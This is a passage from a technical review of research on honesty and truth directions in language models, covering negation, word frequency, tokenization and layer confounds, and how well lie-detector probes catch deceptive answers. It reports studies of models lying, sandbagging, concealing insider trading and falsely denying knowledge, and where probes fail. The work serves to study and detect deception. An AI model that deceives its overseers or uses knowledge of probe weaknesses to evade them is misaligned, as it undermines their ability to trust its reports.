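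Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe that detects this association will look like a truth probe until it is tested on negated statements. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability also reverses under negation. In LLaMA-2-70B, it was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. Probability alone does not explain the results, though, since probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the correlation was negative.

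The same reversal can occur without negation. Marks and Tegmark also compared statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" with similar statements using "smaller". In the 13B model, true and false statements again separated in opposite directions for the two words, but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that probes trained on "larger" and tested on "smaller" were 7% accurate for the 13B model and 55% accurate for the 70B model. A classifier that used only the wording of the statements was 0% accurate. It could do well on "larger" by learning which numbers tend to make the statement true when they come first, but that rule is always wrong for "smaller".

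Choosing antonyms with separate roots, such as "larger" and "smaller", avoids a negative prefix but doesn't guarantee that the direction will transfer. A reversed score doesn't prove that the direction encodes negation.

Training probes on statements together with their opposites helped. Probes trained on both "larger" and "smaller" were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words in the two bigger models. The effect on steering was less consistent. Marks and Tegmark added difference-of-means vectors to the 13B model's activations to make it call false statements true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements like true ones, including negated city statements in the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, but including "smaller" with "larger" lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. Balancing out negation, or another reversal,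 may thus make a vector better for reading but worse for steering.

### A truth direction that negation reverses

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models use two directions for the truth of a statement. One works for all statements, and the other has its sign reversed by negation. Their model of an activation is

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for a set of statements on one topic, all affirmative or all negated. τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G is general, while t_P depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

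For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false lies along t_G + t_P. For negated statements it lies along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between these two differences is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

When t_P is much longer than t_G, the cosine is close to −1, and a probe trained on affirmative statements labels negated ones backwards. When the two are equally long, the cosine is 0 and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. When t_G is longer, the probe transfers to them. Marks and Tegmark saw these three stages in order from early to late layers.

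Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on both affirmative and negated statements so that it could use the general direction, t_G. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting lies in 52 more realistic scenarios, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. A reader of the summary asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features that happened to agree with truth in all of these tests. Bürger agreed that this was possible, since nobody can test every change in the data, but noted that t_G had generalized to new topics and new kinds of statements.

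### Layers and model size since 2025

More recent work shows that the results depend heavily on the model and the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes. However, they set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

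They also used only one layer per model, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the choice of layer can determine the result. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfectly accurate on such statements from layer 4. But on negated statements their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Their AUROC recovered in the middle layers.

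At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, they explained about 33% each, and in later layers t_G explained more. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for the base version of this model, so their partial success may reflect this crossover rather than a limit of the model. Poulis and colleagues likewise argue that the two directions found by Bürger and colleagues, who also used layer 12, belong to a transitional stage of processing.

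The reversal persists into deeper layers in some small models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14, about halfway through the model. A direction extracted from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G reached 0.954 on the negated statements. For the much larger Qwen3-32B, *Social Priors* (2026) reports that t_G had an AUC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements at layer 49.

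Vicidomini also found that the extraction method matters when a dataset contains both affirmative and negated statements. For each fact, Vicidomini subtracted the activation for the false version from that for the true one, and took the main direction of the differences without centring them. This is equivalent to the PCA with flipped signs that Zou and colleagues used. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.96 with t_P and only 0.16 with t_G.

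The formula of Bürger and colleagues explains why the difference of means and PCA can return different directions on a dataset balanced for negation. The differences are proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. With equal numbers of each, t_P cancels in the difference of means, leaving t_G. PCA squares the projections, so t_P does not cancel, and PCA returns the longer of the two directions. A researcher who balances a dataset for negation should therefore use the difference of means, or at least check which direction PCA has returned.

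In the other experiments, Vicidomini avoided negation. He paired "The Sun is a star" with the false statement "The Sun is a planet" rather than "The Sun is not a star", because adding "not" would have mixed polarity with truth. Replacing "dishonest" with "deceitful" follows the same reasoning.

### Do models notice a negative prefix?

The most relevant study of prefixed words uses prompts rather than activations. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, took 2,089 words with negative prefixes or suffixes, such as "unintended", and 2,055 counterparts without them. They asked three models whether each word contained a negation. With an explanation and two examples in the prompt, the models gave these shares of correct answers:

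| Model | Negated words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 99.7% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 76.7% | 93.8% |

These models are old, and current ones would presumably do better. GPT-4 sometimes missed the negation in words with a positive meaning, such as "fearless" and "indispensable". Truong and colleagues take this as a sign that models confuse negation with negative sentiment. But such words accounted for only about 8% of its errors. Many more involved words like "detach" and "downstairs", where it is debatable whether the word contains a negation.

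The models showed this confusion when judging the sentiment of individual words, too. All three were nearly perfect on negative words, but Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2 often labelled neutral words as negative when they had a negative prefix or suffix. In film reviews, replacing words like "uninteresting" with phrases like "not interesting" made the models slightly worse at judging sentiment, so the prefixed words were, if anything, a stronger cue than "not".

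Truong and colleagues also attached prefixes and suffixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly". GPT-4 recognised only 43% of the negated words, and the other two models recognised 58% and 63%. These scores suggest that the models relied largely on knowing the whole word. However, most of the errors involved ambiguous affixes such as "re-" and "a-", so the scores don't show that the models would fail on "dis-".

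How a model splits words into tokens mattered less than one might expect. GPT-4 did well on the task even though its tokenizer kept the negative prefix or suffix as a separate token in only 67% of the words. Separating the prefix with a hyphen, as in "un-intended", still helped, most of all for LLaMA-2-13B, which improved from 76.7% to 95.6%.

### From "not" to "dis-"

The results for negated sentences apply only loosely to "dishonest". To understand "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", a model has to combine the negation with the rest of the sentence, and the early layers may not have done so yet. But it can learn "dishonest" as a word in its own right from the many texts that contain it. By the time information about the persona reaches later tokens, "dishonest" may differ from "deceitful" no more than any two near-synonyms do. The results for invented words fit this view. If it is right,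 the honest/dishonest vector contains less negation than one might expect from the probe experiments.

The probe experiments also measure a different effect from the one that matters for an honest/dishonest vector, where the concern is that "dis-" adds the same component to every word it negates. Bürger and colleagues subtract the mean of each set of statements before fitting t_G and t_P, which removes whatever "not" adds to true and false statements alike. The direction t_P instead describes how negation changes the difference between true and false statements. In the honesty template, the statements are all true and the negation is in the description of the speaker, so t_P is not an obvious confound.

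*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of negation by subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The differences for different concepts had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.62. If each difference consists of a common part and an unrelated part of its own, the common part accounts for about 62% of its squared length. The vectors come from the text encoder of a model that matches captions to images, not from a chat model, and the common part may include other effects of adding a word. Still, if "dis-" behaves at all like "not", negation could make up a large share of a vector extracted from a single pair of words that differ by that prefix.

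A direct test would compare how well the honest/dishonest vector transfers to other pairs. The baseline should be the score gap for a pair such as "truthful" and "untruthful", because the gap for "honest" and "dishonest" also reflects everything peculiar to those two words. Suppose the baseline gap is 8. If the gap is 7 for "honest" and "deceitful" and close to 0 for "visible" and "invisible", the vector contains little negation. If those two gaps are 2 and 6, negation probably dominates. The test should use several pairs of each kind, because "deceitful" is also narrower in meaning than "dishonest", since someone who steals openly is dishonest without deceiving anyone. It should also cover several layers, because the truth directions change quickly from layer to layer.

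Good transfer to "honest" and "deceitful" would rule out negation as the vector's main content. It would not rule out valence, because "deceitful" expresses as much disapproval as "dishonest". Poor transfer would indicate a problem with the vector, not that the model lacks a general direction for honesty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* makes the same distinction for truth probes, whose failures on sycophantic lies did not mean that the model lacked a general direction for truth.

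## Does it encode word frequency, length or the word itself?

Valence and negation are both part of what "dishonest" means, but the word also differs from "honest" in ways that have little to do with meaning. It is rarer and longer, a tokenizer may split it into several pieces, and it is a different word. The vector could encode any of these differences, and how much it does depends largely on which token and layer the researcher reads.

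### Common words tend to be positive

In ordinary English, "honest" is many times as common as "dishonest", and "truthful" is much more common than "untruthful". In 1969 Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and later word counts have mostly supported it.

Valence and word frequency are only weakly related across the whole vocabulary. Kuperman found correlations of 0.18 and 0.28 between them, so each accounts for only about 3 to 8% of the variation in the other. The relationship is much more regular in the pairs that researchers use for concept directions, because the word with a negative prefix is usually both less favourable and rarer. If "honest" is ten times as common as "dishonest" and "kind" is ten times as common as "unkind", both pairs differ by 1 on a log₁₀ scale in the same direction, so averaging them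 preserves the difference.

### How frequency gets into a model's vectors

At each training step, the model raises the probability of the token that actually came next and lowers the probabilities of all the others. Rare tokens are nearly always among those others, so their output vectors, which the model compares with the final activation to get each token's probability, keep moving away from typical activations. Gao and colleagues used this in 2019 to explain why embeddings in the models of the time crowded into a narrow cone. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath had found that word2vec-style word vectors share a large common component and a few dominant directions, partly related to frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises a 2021 finding by Zhou and colleagues that rare words occupied less diverse regions of the embedding space in BERT, an early transformer, which distorted measures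 of similarity.

A token's frequency can also affect the length of its vector, as it does in word2vec. Suppose the vectors for "honest" and "dishonest" pointed in the same direction but had lengths of 1.0 and 1.2. Subtracting them would leave a vector of length 0.2 that reflected only the difference in length.

The relationship between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding varies between models, and between input and output embeddings. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots the lengths for the open model OLMo-1B early in training. The output vectors got longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then shorter again. In the version of the model with separate input embeddings, those embeddings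 had barely moved from their starting lengths. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) studies tokens for single bytes in current models. The length of the output vectors tracked frequency in two Qwen models and MiniCPM5, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.64. In MiniMax the correlation was only 0.06, and the input embeddings were the informative ones. A researcher therefore has to measure the effect in the model being studied, since even its sign is hard to predict.

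Transformers rescale each activation vector before the attention and feed-forward parts use it, so differences in vector length matter less than one might expect. But *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that information about how common a token is remains after rescaling. Some attention heads (the units that draw information from earlier tokens) have a built-in bias towards certain tokens. In one head, this bias had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so it tended to be stronger for rarer tokens. Frequency can therefore affect the activations of later tokens. For example, if "dishonest" gets more attention than "honest" because it is rarer, it will contribute more to the activations of the tokens that follow.

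### Outlier dimensions

In many models, a few dimensions of an activation, called outlier dimensions, have far larger values than the rest for most inputs. In 2022, Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of these values in BERT's hidden layers correlated with the frequency of the input token, though less so in later layers.

Newer models show a different link with frequency. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen et al., 2025) reports between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight models. In five of the models, these dimensions clearly promoted frequent words as the next token. Pythia-12B had 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Setting those 36 to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When all the other dimensions were set to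 zero instead, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 text fragments.

The last layer's outlier dimensions depend on how common the predicted word is, not on how common the word just read is. In the honesty template, the frequency of the last token cancels out, but the model may still predict rarer words after a dishonest persona than after an honest one. A vector from the last layer could include that difference. Vectors from the middle layers are less likely to, because most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers.

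*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to find frequency directions that don't line up with single coordinates of the activation. The method calculates the activation that would predict the tokens' frequencies, then identifies the directions in the output matrix that most favour common tokens. Projecting an honesty vector onto those directions would show how much of the vector they account for.

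A researcher could also test for frequency by putting a hundred neutral adjectives, from very common to very rare, into the template, scoring their activations with the honest/dishonest vector, and plotting the scores against log frequency. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in frequency, "honest" is ten times as common as "dishonest", and their scores differ by 8. Frequency would then explain about 0.5 of the 8, or 6%.

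### How tokenizers split the words

A language model receives tokens rather than letters, so the difference in length between "honest" and "dishonest" matters mainly as a difference in token count. Many tokenizers build their vocabularies by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, regardless of where prefixes begin or end.

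Truong and colleagues checked how often the tokenizers of several models keep a negative prefix or suffix as a token of its own. These are some of their results, with the word "anticlinal" as an example:

| Tokenizer | Split of "anticlinal" | Negative prefix or suffix kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | anti-clin-al | 75% |
| GPT-4 | antic-l-inal | 67% |
| LLaMA-2 | ant-ic-l-inal | 66% |
| GPT-2 | antic-l-inal | 61% |
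| BERT | anti-clin-al | 52% |

In most of the failures, the prefix or suffix was merged into a longer token, as "anti" is in "antic". The same would happen if a tokenizer split "dishonest" into "dish" and "onest". The token "dish" would appear mostly in texts about food, and it would be common even though "dishonest" is fairly rare, so the frequencies of the pieces can differ greatly from the frequency of the word. The prefix also has no token of its own if the vocabulary has "dishonest" as a single token.

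How the tokenizer split a word made little difference to whether models recognised the negation, even when the split hid the prefix. Truong and colleagues also collected 330 words that begin or end with a token that only looks like a negative prefix or suffix. Flan-T5 judged 95.8% of these correctly, and most of its errors were words like "unidirectional", whose first token is "un". The later layers apparently combine the tokens into a word whose meaning the model already knows. The split should therefore matter most for vectors taken from early layers.

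It is easy to check how the usual honesty words are tokenized for any model with a public vocabulary. *Gemma 2 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)* lists every token of Google's Gemma 2 in a searchable file. The vocabulary in Ollama's *gemma4*, a packaged version of the newer Gemma 4, contains both "un" and "dis" as tokens that can start a word, so either prefix can be a separate token, though a longer token may still include it. It also contains "a" and "an" as single tokens, so switching between them in the honesty template does not change the number of tokens.

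The check has to use the exact prompt. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) gives an example in which "signature" is one token after a space but two tokens, "sign" and "ature", without one. So a word can be one token inside a template and two on its own at the start of a prompt.

### What an extra token does to the rest of the prompt

If "honest" takes one token and "dishonest" takes two, every later token in the dishonest prompt shifts by one position. The effect of this shift depends on how the model represents position.

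GPT-2 adds a learned vector p(k) to the embedding of the token in place k. If "Earth" is in place 20 of the honest prompt and place 21 of the dishonest one, subtraction leaves p(20) − p(21) even before the first layer. Cutting the facts off at every possible length reduces this difference. If the last token falls in each of K consecutive places, starting at place k, the average is

(1/K) × [(p(k) − p(k+1)) + (p(k+1) − p(k+2)) + …] = (p(k) − p(k+K)) / K

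The position vectors between the first and last each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. With ten places, only a tenth of the difference between the first and last vectors remains. Using more templates reduces this confound, unlike valence or negation, because the position difference changes from one template to the next. PCA does not benefit from this cancellation in the same way as the difference of means.

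Most current models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position. This makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. An extra token in "dishonest" doesn't change the distances among later tokens, but it moves them further from everything before the word, such as the system prompt, and gives attention one more token to draw on. Both effects are probably small in a long prompt. A researcher could measure them by adding a meaningless token to one of two identical honest prompts, subtracting the activations, and checking how far the difference points along the honesty vector.

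Turner and colleagues padded the shorter prompt, which avoids the shift. However, a padding token may then line up with part of a word, and the difference between those two tokens becomes part of the vector.

### The word's own token or a later one

When researchers read the activation at the contrasting word, as with "Love" and "Hate", the two activations start from different embeddings. This difference stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. It contains everything the embeddings encode about the two tokens, including frequency. If the tokenizer splits a word, researchers may be comparing a whole word with the last piece of another.

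At a later token that both prompts share, the activations can differ only in what attention has passed on from earlier tokens. Training favours passing on information that helps predict the text, such as the kind of person speaking. The adjective's rarity is much less useful for this, but the exact word can also help, because texts often repeat words and transformers have attention heads that specialise in copying them. Reading at a later token therefore reduces the influence of the word's form but does not remove information about which word it was.

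Zou and colleagues also have a template that uses the same concept word in both prompts. They ask the model to "Consider the amount of" a concept in a text, insert the text, and end the prompt with "The amount of" that concept "is". For honesty, both prompts would contain the word "honesty" in the same places, so its frequency and tokens could not affect the difference between them. The prompts would differ only in the inserted texts and any confounds those texts bring. Zou and colleagues use this template for concepts the model is asked to recognise, and the persona-style contrast for what they call functions, which are things the model does, such as being honest or following instructions.

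### How the influence of a word changes through the layers

The best evidence on the choice of layer comes from the story-based vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues. They scored 3.3 million story tokens in Qwen3-8B by projecting each activation onto the concept vector. They also measured each word's polarity, or how closely it matched words typical of one side of the contrast. The correlation between a token's score and its own word's polarity fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output, which means the variation explained fell from about 13% to less than 1%.

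The influence of the preceding words did not fade in the same way. Its correlation with the score levelled off around layer 12 and was still 0.44 at layer 22. This matters for word pairs because "honest" or "dishonest" is always a preceding word in the honesty template. The fall from 0.36 to 0.075 is reassuring about the token at which the researcher reads the activation, but it does not suggest that the effect of a word earlier in the prompt disappears. Some of the 0.44 correlation must come from the meaning of the story, since stories about a concept contain words related to it.

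The type of token also affected how well the two sides separated. In the embeddings, content words such as nouns and verbs separated them best, but from layer 7 onward punctuation did best and content words worst. At layer 22, the signal-to-noise ratios were 2.16 for punctuation, 1.90 for function words such as "the", and 1.64 for content words. A full stop has little meaning of its own, so its activation may have more room to summarize the preceding text. By this measure, the end of a sentence is a better place to read a concept than the last word of a fact cut off mid-sentence.

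Scherbakov and colleagues also added a small push to the activations along different directions and measured how much the feed-forward part strengthened or weakened it. At layer 10, the feed-forward part cancelled about 33% of a push along directions for individual marker words, compared with 19% for concept vectors. Five rounds at these rates would leave about 14% of the push along a word direction and 35% along a concept direction, if nothing else changed. The percentages vary from layer to layer, but pushes along marker-word directions also shrank faster at layer 22.

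Choosing a middle layer should help much more against word identity than against sentiment. The best predictor of a direction's survival was how much activations normally vary along it, and concept vectors survived almost exactly as well as other directions with similar variance. Few tokens differ along a direction specific to one word, so it shrinks quickly. Sentiment varies a lot between texts, so a sentiment component would probably survive as well as honesty does.

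Researchers often choose the layer by how well it separates their prompts or by how strongly steering there changes the model's output. *Representation Tuning* (2024) uses both criteria for honesty. It projects activations onto principal components to find promising layers and token positions, then keeps the settings that most change the share of honest answers. The first step alone can't rule out a word-identity confound, because a direction that encodes only which of the two words appears can separate the prompts perfectly.

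### What happens when the distinctive words are removed

Stories about opposite behaviour also use different words. In the stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 English stories on one side and in none on the other. Scherbakov and colleagues tested how well word use alone separates the two sides by building a classifier from word and two-word counts, without a language model. Its median AUROC on held-out stories was 0.986 across the 1,036 pairs, and removing 107 common function words lowered this only to 0.984. Truthfulness and lying were among the hardest to tell apart by vocabulary, at 0.834. A vector that recorded only words could therefore have passed the usual tests for most concepts.

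To see whether their vectors were of this kind, the researchers took ten concept pairs and found the 30 most distinctive English words for each side of each pair. They replaced these 60 words with neutral nouns such as "thing", "place" or "matter" throughout the stories on both sides, then extracted the vectors again from Qwen3-8B. As a control, they did the same with 60 other words from the stories.

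| Concept pairs | Cosine with the original vector |
|---|---|
| Eight of the ten, including self-preservation and trust in government | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Universalism | 0.91 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 |
| All ten, with other words replaced | at least 0.98 |

A cosine of 0.96 means that about 92% of the new vector's squared length lies along the old one. For "utilitarian push", the figure is 61%, so that vector depended a lot on its vocabulary. The other results are strong evidence that a few distinctive words did not produce the vectors. They are weaker evidence that vocabulary doesn't matter at all, because 60 replacements leave many related words in place. If "survival" becomes "place", a story about self-preservation can still mention danger and escape. The distinctive words may also have been more frequent than the control words, and if so, the control changed less of the text. None of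 the ten pairs concerned honesty.

Vocabulary still mattered, because vectors from separate sets of stories agreed less when the two sides used similar words. The similarity of the two sides' word counts alone predicted this agreement, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65. Truthfulness versus lying was among the 5% of pairs with the least agreement. Differences in vocabulary may therefore make a vector look more reliable. A single word pair is the extreme case, since the same two words distinguish the two sides in every prompt.

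Masking works for stories because they express a concept in many ways, so a researcher can remove some of those expressions and see whether the rest gives the same direction. The honesty template expresses the concept only through the phrase "an honest" or "a dishonest". Replacing both phrases with "a thing" would make the two prompts identical and the vector zero. The closest alternative is to use near-synonyms, but "sincere" and "deceitful" have their own frequencies, tokens and shades of meaning.

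## Does it encode honesty, or a role the model was told to play?

The honesty template puts the same true statements after both instructions, so a vector extracted this way can't reflect the difference between true and false text. It may represent little more than an instruction to play a liar.

When a model obeys such an instruction and says that Berlin is the capital of France, several things happen together. The statement is false, the model is presumably trying to mislead someone, it is playing an assigned role, and the conversation is about lying. A vector could track any of these. They come apart in other texts, and this is what each kind of vector would count as dishonest:

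| Text | Falsehood | Intent to deceive | Assigned role | Talk about lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere mistake | yes | no | no | no |
| A lie that nobody asked for | yes | yes | no | no |
| A true answer meant to mislead | no | yes | no | no |
| A true statement after "Pretend you're a dishonest person" | no | possibly | yes | partly |
| An accurate report of a fraud trial | no | no | no | yes |

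The entry is "possibly" because researchers cut the statements short. After "The Earth orbits", a model in the dishonest role may be preparing a false ending. True but misleading answers are also a practical concern. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive without stating anything false.

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one states what it believes. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is honest when it says "Sydney" and lying when it says "Canberra" to deceive, even though Canberra is the right answer. A lie detector therefore has to compare a statement with the model's belief, and a probe for true statements does this only when that belief is correct.

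### Detectors that react to talk about lying

Zou and colleagues tried their lie detector on a story about a student who got a D− and threw away the teacher's gradebook. The teacher then asks everyone to report their own grade. The model first answers that it would admit to the D−. When the user adds that the student needs to avoid a bad grade, the model answers that it would claim a B+, and the detector reacts more strongly, as it should. But the detector also reacts to the words "say that I did better" in the honest answer, where the model mentions the temptation to lie but rejects it.

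Zou and colleagues' immorality detector had a similar fault. It activated when a model considered threatening children with a gun, but also on the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the detector may not reliably track intent.

Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, built a detector of the same type for Mistral-7B and looked for more false alarms. It worked well on requests for facts and lies. About three quarters of the time, tokens scored above 0.8 for facts and below 0.1 for lies, where 1 is complete honesty. However, it also fired when the model:

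- described a common misconception as a misconception;
- wrote fiction on request;
- wrote correct code, unless the task was as familiar as printing "hello world";
- correctly subtracted 3 from 10 "qubiots", an invented currency, though not from 10 dollars;
- answered "No" rather than "Yes" to "Do you like dogs?"

Discussion of lying explains only the first of these. Levy suggests that the detector responds whenever the model does something other than recall facts. The reaction to "No" is also a sign of the negation confound, which Levy had first noticed on ten questions that call for a negative answer, such as "Can dogs breathe underwater?" Adding fiction to the training data as examples of honesty stopped the false alarms on fiction but not those on reasoning tasks.

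The detector also fired on answers about things that don't exist, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion". Levy counts this as a success, and users would want such answers flagged. But the answers are dishonest only if the model represents them as made up, and the test did not establish that it does.

### From instructed lies to uninstructed ones

A practical lie detector has to catch lies that nobody requested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested this with a probe trained on almost the same instruction pairs that Zou and colleagues used. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest answers.

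Natarajan and colleagues then trained such a probe for the smaller model Gemma 2 9B, using "an honest person" and "a deceptive person", and tested it on ten datasets of deception. The average AUROC was 0.689, but the results varied widely. They also wrote prompt pairs for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and recorded the best result for each dataset:

| Dataset | Honest/deceptive pair | Best specific pair |
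|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The standard probe did best on the convincing game, where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie. It did worse than guessing on known facts under pressure. The scores in the right-hand column are optimistic because the researchers chose the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained usable differences between honest and deceptive answers.

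Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompt, true statements, layer and token position. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of statements only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect intent to deceive rather than particular content. But the prompt sets both the intent and the role, so a probe that detected only the assigned role would produce the same pattern. These percentages also depend on how widely they varied each factor.

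Some evidence suggests that the deception probes do not respond to just any role. Natarajan and colleagues included control prompts for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking and harmless role-play. Probes trained on these prompts gave scores that correlated with one another and formed a group separate from the deception probes. The deception probes could still be detecting either a deceptive role or an intention to deceive.

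*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared prompts that told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to be honest or deceptive with prompts that only gave it a reason to deceive. Luikham computed a difference-of-means direction for each setting from the response tokens. The two directions had a cosine of 0.52 for made-up answers and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. They clearly overlap, but the shared part accounts for only about 27% of the squared length for made-up answers and 19% for omissions.

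A probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on uninstructed deception, with the best combination of token positions. A probe trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.981 in its own setting and 0.999 on instructed deception. It may transfer better because it has to learn something subtler to detect uninstructed lies. Luikham labelled the instructed examples by their prompts, so a probe could identify them perfectly by detecting the instruction.

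Results are much worse when a lie consists of denying knowledge. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest responses, includes cases in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained the same way at a middle layer ranked the responses well, but it caught none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. On most of the benchmark's other datasets, instruction-pair probes were also near chance at this threshold.

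More varied roles are one possible remedy. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had models play several honest and deceptive characters. Probes that used only the main directions of variation among these characters transferred better than probes on raw activations. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the contrast between deceptive and honest characters for the 70B model. Its AUROC on denials of knowledge was 0.148 at the benchmark's layer, and it improved when they added characters who falsely claim not to know things.

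The improvement came mostly from the wording. Nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials and many of the honest answers are not, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. For a fairer test, Al Zami and colleagues took 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer, their three main role-play directions did no better on these than random directions in Llama and Qwen. They were at the edge of the random range in Gemma, and one exceeded it in Mistral.

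A direction for knowledge did better on the same sentences. Al Zami and colleagues had each model deny knowing the answers to 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, then subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. This direction separated false from honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. A denial is a lie when the model knows the answer, and contrasting honest with dishonest roles had largely failed to capture whether it did.

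Training on realistic lies doesn't solve the problem by itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies in 12 settings and trained the models themselves to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Poor transfer is therefore not limited to word pairs, although a single pair gives a detector the least variety to learn from.

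### Honesty or obedience

Some of the worst results follow the pattern in one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, where the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer, which departs from the role, as deceptive.

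The honesty template could produce exactly this error. Let R be +1 for the honest instruction and −1 for the dishonest one, and let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The product RT is then +1 when the statement obeys the instruction and −1 when it doesn't. Suppose the score of a text along some direction is

score = rR + tT + oRT

where r, t and o are the effects of the role, the truth of the statement and obedience. All the statements in the template are true, so T is always +1, and the honest score minus the dishonest score is

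(r + t + o) − (−r + t − o) = 2r + 2o

The effect of truth cancels, but the effects of role and obedience can't be separated. With false statements, the same subtraction would give 2r − 2o. Averaging the two results would leave only the effect of role, and half the difference between them would leave only the effect of obedience. The effect of obedience may be weaker early in a statement, because an unfinished statement such as "The Earth orbits" could still end in a way that obeys or disobeys the instruction.

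von Klinski and colleagues measured how much such confounds affect existing probes. Besides the test in which a wrong answer follows the formatting rule and the right answer breaks it, they collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, a model answered once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer stood after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high value means that true answers score as more honest:

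| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest/untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honest/dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
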